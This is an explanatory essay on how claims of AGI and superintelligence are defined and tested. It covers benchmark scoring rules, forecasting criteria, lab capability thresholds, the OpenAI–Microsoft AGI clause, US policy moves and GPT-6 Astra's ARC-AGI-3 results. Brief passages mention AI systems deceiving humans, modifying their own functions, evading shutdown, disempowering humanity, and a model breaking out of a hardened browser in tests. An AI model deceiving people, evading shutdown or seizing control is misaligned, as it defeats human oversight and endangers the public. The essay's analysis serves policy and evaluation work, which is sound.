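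In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs in a harness that lets it act as an agent. This is plausible because a harness can save notes and give them back to the model later, but it raises the question of whether those notes count as the system's memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they accept that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that can create an illusion of generality.

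*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which offers a framework for judging AGI claims, credits the ten-ability definition with fixing its structure in advance. A lab can't drop memory from the list after a bad result without openly revising the definition. But the definition doesn't make clear whether performing only when prompted is enough. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous, so a system could score 100% on the ten abilities and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

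The blog post *A bad definition of AGI* makes a more basic complaint, that GPT-5 lacks something most people have and that the ten abilities don't capture. It compares the model to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. The post says the missing quality is hard to describe, so a tester can't simply add it to the list. But if a system scored 100% and still behaved like that hairdresser, we would have good reason to think the list was incomplete.

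### Averages, "most" and "every"

The rule for combining scores can by itself determine the result. Suppose the pass mark for each ability is 90%, and a system scores 95% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory. It would pass if the rule required passing most abilities, but fail if the rule required passing all ten.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten | (9 × 95% + 0%) ÷ 10 | 85.5% |
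| Pass most abilities | 9 of 10 | Pass |
| Pass every ability | 9 of 10 | Fail |

Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about their own total. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

An average makes sense when strengths can make up for weaknesses. If a company can hand a system the 85% of tasks it does well and give the rest to people, the average is a fair guide to how much work the system saves. But if nearly every job needs all ten abilities, a zero in one ability could make the system fail at nearly every job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. This comparison supports the "every ability" rule, even though their headline number is a sum.

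*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict version of that rule. A system reaches a level only if it meets the threshold in every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Its score in each family is its worst result across several sets of tests. This prevents a lab from hiding a weakness, but it also means that one badly designed test can keep a good system from reaching a level.

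People would do poorly under an "every ability" rule too. Suppose the pass mark for each of the ten abilities is the human median. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them, because (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher, but it must be below half. A system that beats the median on all ten has therefore done something most people can't.

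*Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a measure between the average and the "every ability" rule. It uses generalised means: raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, then take the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. For the imaginary system with nine scores of 95% and one of 0%, *p* = ½ gives (0.9 × √0.95)² ≈ 77%, and the result falls to 0% as *p* reaches zero. The proposed measure combines the results over a range of values of *p*. GPT-5 gets about 24% on it, compared with an ordinary average of 58% (the paper's figure, one point above the published total). The lower figure comes from applying a heavier penalty for unevenness to the same kind of scores, not from a new test of GPT-5.

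### Criteria that forecasters fix in advance

Forecasters need a pass mark long before there is a system to test, or nobody could tell afterwards whose forecast was right. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions about AGI.

The easier question is when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. Metaculus (2023) defines this as a single unified system that can satisfy a list of criteria, all easy for a typical college-educated person. One criterion is reliably passing the type of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.

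The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has criteria that at least some humans can meet. They include a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions. The change from "typical" to "at least some" humans allows for tasks that most people would fail.

Both questions require a single system to meet every criterion, so a developer can't combine separate programs that each meet one. Turing tests are a weak criterion. Morris and colleagues think they often show how easy people are to fool, though two hours of hard questions should make fooling people harder.

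The rules for settling a question need as much care as the criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three decide by majority vote. The official date is when somebody first describes the system in public.

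That rule is practical for a forecasting site, but it makes the answer less useful for checking a lab's claims. If Metaculus resolves the question based on a lab's own statement, the resolution isn't independent confirmation of that statement. It's worth checking whether anyone demonstrated the system on each criterion.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts AGI as having arrived when most members of its expert panel agree that it exists. To qualify, a system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A panel can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But the vote measures opinion, and the panelists could all be relying on the same misleading demonstration, so the reasons they give are better evidence than the vote count.

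### Capability thresholds in place of AGI

Labs can also test for narrower abilities without using the terms AGI or superintelligence. A capability threshold is a specific ability that requires set precautions under a lab's safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

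A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level.

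OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

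These results are strong evidence for part of the first condition, because Astra found unknown flaws in well-protected software and built working attacks on them. They are weaker evidence that it can do this in "many" systems and at "all severity levels". OpenAI describes one browser, one operating system and V8, and doesn't say how many systems would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the decision the same day. It relied on OpenAI's announcement and a briefing, so it adds no independent evidence about what Astra can do.

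OpenAI relies partly on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It sets scores in advance on its automated tests, and a model that reaches them may have crossed the threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then applies what the framework calls "holistic judgment" to all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can call in outside evaluators, but it still judges its own model.

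Even so, the cyber claim is more credible than most AGI claims. OpenAI published the two conditions in April 2025, more than 16 months before it applied them to Astra, and barely changed the wording. The decision also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to restrict access to its most advanced cyber abilities. A company normally gains by announcing AGI, so a claim that delays its own product deserves somewhat more trust, although news of a dangerously capable model is also good publicity.

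The threshold for AI self-improvement comes closest to the older idea of superintelligence. A model reaches Critical in this category if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it speeds up research so much that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. The speed-up would cut that step to four weeks, so it must have taken about 20 weeks in 2024. Good's "intelligence explosion" had no numbers, while this threshold specifies how much faster progress must be and for how long, although the lab still decides what counts as a generation.

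Capability thresholds are a poor measure of generality. A model could reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity even if it remembered nothing from past conversations. Another might be no use to a hacker despite matching a well-educated adult at everything. Readers who want to know how dangerous a system is may learn more from the thresholds than from whether it counts as AGI.

### Can a score capture intelligence?

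Many researchers doubt that high benchmark scores show general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, since a developer can increase a system's skill with enough training data. A student who has memorised twenty years of past papers may likewise do well in the exam but struggle with a new kind of question. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people also reject defining AGI by test performance and look instead to a system's internal workings or its economic impact.

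Chollet's objection is a good reason to distrust a pass and to keep the tasks new and private, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss a failure. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation or learn an unfamiliar rule lacks an ability that people have, however we define intelligence. A test can therefore catch false claims even if no score could prove that a claim is true.

A claim without a pass mark cannot be wrong, so it gives a reader no information about the system. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang never defined the term, but it also criticises Marcus, who had helped to write the ten-ability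 definition and in this dispute used a different list of ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements are closer to superintelligence. A denial with a movable pass mark can't be wrong either. Anyone may grade a system against the ten abilities, so Huang and Marcus could each have published their marks for Astra and argued about those.

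## When a contract or a law depends on the word

When money or a prison sentence depends on whether a system counts as AGI or superintelligence, the people who decide have a stake in the answer. From 2019 until 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In September 2026, US politicians put "superintelligence" into an executive order and a bill.

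### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building products, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison, a clause in their agreement said that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI had defined AGI in its 2018 Charter, but Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

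In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported the agreement in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

A profit test is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but it leaves room for dispute. The reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI wouldn't need to have earned the money, and someone would have to forecast what a system could earn. The wording also doesn't say how long a system could take to reach $100 billion. A system that makes $2 billion a year would need 50 years, while one that makes $25 billion a year would need four. A narrow system could also pass, since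 a program that designs very profitable drugs might earn $100 billion without being able to write a letter.

*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one high-performing model. The companies had not disclosed the 2023 agreement, so it is unclear how this power fitted with the $100 billion test. If both applied, OpenAI would have needed a forecast of enormous profits to declare AGI, but it might have been free to make that forecast itself.

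On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Confirmation by the panel would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, though OpenAI would have spread the payments over a longer period. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so it had less to lose than under the original clause.

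A joint statement on 27 February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. This confirmed that the contract contained a definition, but the statement didn't disclose what it was or whether it still included the $100 billion figure.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI became free to offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft published the same terms on its site.

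The table compares the two sets of terms. The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud business.

| Microsoft's position | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Exclusive rights, and the API only on Azure | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
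| OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, with or without AGI | Through 2032 |
| Using OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Limits on computing power until someone declared AGI | Not mentioned |

The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, but Willison infers from its phrase about technology progress that the clause has ended, and notes that The Verge, a technology news site, came to the same conclusion. The inference is strong for the payments, which now have a fixed end date, and for exclusivity, which Microsoft has already given up. It is weaker for research methods and the limits on computing power. The announcement summarizes a contract that outsiders can't read, and the parts it leaves out could still depend on the word AGI.

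### Who gained from a declaration

Under the original clause, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration would free its technology from Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had a reason to deny for as long as possible that AGI had been reached. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return and carrying on without them. But OpenAI also had good reason not to cut Microsoft off, because it still needed the money and computers Microsoft supplied. Nolan puts Microsoft's investment since 2019 at more than $13 billion.

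The $100 billion test protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI, since a model that was merely good at exams wouldn't meet it. But the conflict remained, because Microsoft would still have lost its rights just when OpenAI's technology became most valuable.

By the time of the panel, Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which slightly reduced the conflict. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion in revenue share one year and a verdict of AGI cancelled the payment, Microsoft's stake would entitle it to about $2.7 billion of what OpenAI saved. Microsoft would still be about $7.3 billion worse off, so it would probably hope that the panel said no. But a declaration of AGI would also have lifted the limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI.

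Since April 2026, OpenAI's payments have not depended on whether it has AGI. As far as the published terms show, its executives can now use the word without starting a review or ending a payment. Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" four months after the amendment. If he had said it in December 2025, Microsoft's lawyers might have asked whether he was making a declaration under the contract.

Before April 2026, the most convincing announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI would have come from Microsoft, because Microsoft stood to lose by it.

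### What a panel can settle

When OpenAI announced the panel, it didn't name any members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how they would define AGI. The companies amended the agreement one day short of six months later, and they don't appear to have named a panel or published its criteria before then.

A panel would have stopped OpenAI from judging its own claim, which is why Nolan calls the change a win for Microsoft. But independent experts still need a definition. Three experts applying the one in OpenAI's Charter could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they might read the Charter's terms differently. Anyone who knew their views in advance could then decide the result by choosing the panel's members, which published criteria would make much harder.

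The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. It could have rejected a premature claim, but it couldn't have found that OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. This gap mattered little in a contract that gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI, but it would matter a great deal under a law that punished companies for building such a system.

In the end, the companies replaced the milestone with dates and a cap on payments. They said they wanted predictability and flexibility, and it is easier to check whether a date such as 2030 has arrived than whether a machine meets a definition of AGI. With billions of dollars at stake, they apparently preferred not to depend on the word AGI, even with a panel to interpret it. This is only modest evidence against panels in general, because this one never considered a claim and the companies were also settling other issues in the same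 deal, such as OpenAI's freedom to use rival clouds.

### The executive order on "Super Intelligence"

President Trump announced a new name for AI at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, objecting that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

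The order's opening section claims that today's most advanced systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". But the order's definition of "Super Intelligence" sets a much lower bar, covering whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already defines as artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley's guide to the order, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set.

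A spam filter and a program that recommends films both arguably meet this definition. The spam filter, for example, decides which emails to hide from its user. An agency that announces a new Super Intelligence project may therefore be buying ordinary software of this kind.

An executive order can't amend a statute, so the law, companies and individuals can all keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains this limit and reports an objection from Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne. He considers the new name misleading and argues that if it also covers today's chatbots, it becomes harder to discuss how to govern the most advanced systems.

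He is right that the order creates an ambiguity, but the legal effect has been small so far. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the new terms on 16 November and said that companies sending it information had no new obligations, according to International Business Times UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Wiley sees more potential for trouble later if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

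The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the President proposed legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence. The proposal, which only Congress could turn into law, had to assess whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI, and list any changes that other laws would need. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and none appears to have become public by the start of December.

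The choice between a new name and a new threshold could have large effects. If a law required hospitals to report every AI system they use, and Congress changed only the name, hospitals would go on reporting the same systems. If Congress also limited the definition to systems that outperform humans in most fields, a program that reads X-rays would probably drop off the list, because it does only one thing. Congress would also need somebody to test which systems were above the threshold. The order calls for a definition that reflects the abilities in its opening section, but that section refers to amplifying "human ingenuity" and unlocking "new forms of creativity", which are too vague to build a test from.

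### A bill that would ban superintelligence

In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules.

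The sponsors have described the ban in two materially different ways. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an undated summary by Sanders and Casar, the ban covers any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the press release of 23 September, available in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed humans across "most domains".

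Suppose a system is better than humans in 30 domains out of 100 and equal to them in the other 70. It matches or exceeds humans in all 100, so it is illegal under the summary. But it exceeds them in only 30, which is not "most", so this part of the press release's definition doesn't cover it.

The summary's wording is closer to what most labs call AGI. A system that only just met the DeepMind researchers' definition of AGI would probably count as superintelligence under the summary. The summary's definition might even cover systems that exist today. Hindustan Times cites Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego who co-wrote a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Chen doesn't think anybody has shown that superintelligence has arrived, because he uses the word for systems that surpass leading experts in almost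 all areas of thought. If he is right about human-level intelligence, a ban using the summary's definition could cover systems that he wouldn't call superintelligent.

Neither version specifies which humans the system has to match or exceed, a gap that OpenAI's Charter has too.

Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This condition resembles the capability thresholds in labs' safety policies because it doesn't depend on how many things the system can do. It is also difficult to test, since regulators can't let a system try to overthrow a government. They would have to rely on partial evidence, such as the system's ability to break into computers or evade shutdown.

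The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" are more specific. Roll Call lists three: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Experts can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. "Deceiving humans" would need its own threshold, since it could mean anything from bluffing at poker to hiding a cyberattack.

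Precise wording would matter more here than in the OpenAI contract because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The new department could reduce this risk by issuing detailed tests, if the bill gave it the power to do so.

The bill would also reverse the incentive OpenAI had under its contract, because a lab that announced superintelligence would come close to confessing to a crime. Labs would have a reason to describe their systems modestly, to avoid tests that might show greater capabilities, and perhaps to stop naming divisions after superintelligence. A regulator under this law could not wait for a company's declaration, as the OpenAI panel would have.

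The bill isn't likely to become law soon. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That improves the bill's chances of getting a hearing, but Trump opposes broad federal oversight of AI and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The sponsors would also have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

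### What companies tell investors

US securities law already limits what a company can claim about AI when it is raising money. It forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and it applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones.

Courts generally don't treat vague praise as fraud. They call it puffery and reason that no sensible investor would rely on it. "Our AI is revolutionary" is puffery, but someone could check "our AI answered 95% of customers' questions correctly last month" against the company's records. Even an opinion can be legally misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. A listed company's forecasts have some protection in investor lawsuits if the company gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

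In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, settled a case against Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser. Delphia had claimed that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed, and the firm paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought the case under the rules for investment advisers, which also forbid misleading statements. It didn't need a definition of artificial intelligence, because it could check whether Delphia had used the data as described.

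A lab that tells investors "we have entered the AGI era" is probably safer from such a case than one that says "our system does 60% of our customers' accounting work without help", because the 60% figure could turn out to be false. The law can therefore encourage labs to keep their milestone claims vague. A precise claim in a document for investors also deserves more weight than a slogan at a product launch, because the company takes a legal risk by making it.

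On 28 November 2026, Trump criticised a Fox News presenter for saying "AI" and wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. He didn't specify who would have to use it. International Business Times UK, citing the Washington Post, reported that the SEC had announced no formal change by 29 November, though it had already used the term for a roundtable on 9 November.

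The SEC has several ways to pressure companies to use the term "super intelligence", according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). It could issue guidance, or its staff could question companies whose filings use the old term. One statute also lets it define terms and tell companies that a similar term would be misleading. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

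If such a rule used the executive order's definition, a company with nothing more advanced than a spam filter would have to tell its shareholders that it uses super intelligence. That statement would be accurate under the rule, so a shareholder misled into thinking the company's software surpassed the best humans would have little ground for complaint.

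## Checking a claim of AGI against public tests

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on the same day its president linked the model to the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 40 test scores, and outside organisations published more. Astra is therefore a good case for checking how much of an AGI claim public scores can settle.

### The statements of September 2026

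At a press briefing, Greg Brockman said he expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model." He also called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

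Brockman was less guarded about his own opinion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* that he had put himself at "70 to 80% there" in April. But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites that exchange from The New Stack and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

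Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said much the same on the Sources podcast a few days earlier. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. He thought declaring AGI would have no significance. Neither he nor OpenAI's president offered a testable definition.

Several press reports stated Brockman's view more firmly than he did. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is fairly close to his personal opinion but drops his hedges, although the article quotes him leaving readers to decide for themselves. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* goes further and turns one executive's opinion into a company claim, saying that OpenAI "claims GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival" of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate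 as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

Reporters also gave their readers different definitions. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work at least as well as humans, but OpenAI's Charter says "most". The Next Web used OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Someone who read only Fortune would expect far more of Astra than someone who read only The Next Web.

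Jensen Huang declared without qualification on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." In the same post, he promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips his company sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution that day. Huang had already made one such announcement that year, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). AGI can't have arrived with Astra if it had already arrived with those agents.

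ARC Prize, the organisation behind Astra's most quoted score, was more careful. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes the model as meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose founders include François Chollet. The player sees a two-dimensional grid and gets no instructions. It has to experiment to work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

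The score measures how efficiently a system plays. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that median is 40, a system that finishes the level in 80 actions scores lower on it than one that finishes in 40. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the reasoning a system does before each move does not count against it.

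ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is not a human score on the same scale as the AI scores, though many reports put the two side by side. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. A score well below 100% makes sense, because half of those who finish a level need at least the median number of actions, and some people don't finish. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, so an independent estimate would be useful.

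### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra on its Semi-Private games, which it does not publish. It used two harnesses that differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also gets its earlier private reasoning back, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary.

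OpenAI had complained about the first arrangement in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

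ARC Prize ran Astra with six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the harness both contributed to Astra's 99.9%. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with the maximum in the Standard one. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's July experiment, though on different games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the Astra comparison, but its headline goes too far by crediting only the harness.

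One company's result suggests that the harness may matter even more. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company is reporting on its own product, but if an independent tester gets the same result on the Semi-Private games, a score of 99.9% will seem much less unique to Astra.

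Each of the two figures answers its own question:

- **Is Astra better than other models?** Use the Standard harness, which is the same for every company. Astra scored 62.7%, Opus 5 about 30% and Sol 7.8%.
- **What can Astra do with the software OpenAI built for it?** Use the Provider Adapter harness, which gave 99.9%.
- **Can Astra learn new games as a person does?** This is harder. People remember their own thoughts between moves, which favors the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize believes, however, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra hasn't done so.

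The most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, uses a different harness for each model. The Next Web admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. OpenAI's announcement puts the two numbers in the same row, with a footnote about Astra's harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is still 55 points, down from 92.

Astra's efficiency is perhaps more impressive than its total. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra has now matched human efficiency.

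The measure doesn't include money, though. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted. At that rate, $18,817 would pay for more than 1,400 human attempts.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a goal that a player can reach, unlike a manager's decision about which of four projects to cancel.

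### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's definition of AGI is about "most economically valuable work", which has little to do with puzzle games. Testing a claim against that definition would require comparing the system with human workers on a broad sample of the paid work they do.

Among public tests, OpenAI's benchmark GDPval comes closest to testing a claim of AGI. It covers knowledge work in 44 occupations, and models must produce what a professional would, such as a document or a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals from each occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to perform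 at or above the level of human experts on well-specified tasks.

A score of 70.9% does not necessarily mean that the model outperforms people, because the score counts ties as well as wins. A model that won 30% of the comparisons, tied 41% and lost 29% would score 71% but be about as good as the professionals. The Charter's standard is "outperform", so a reader needs separate figures for wins and ties.

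On the day OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, the company's launch tables for Astra had no score for GDPval, the benchmark that best fits the Charter. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on it.

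The launch tables do include other tests of office work:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several programs | 41.4% | 18.1% |

Astra is ahead of Sol on all three. But OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so they can't show whether it outperforms humans. For example, the case for AGI would be much weaker if an accountant scored 95% on Agents' Last Exam than if they scored 50%.

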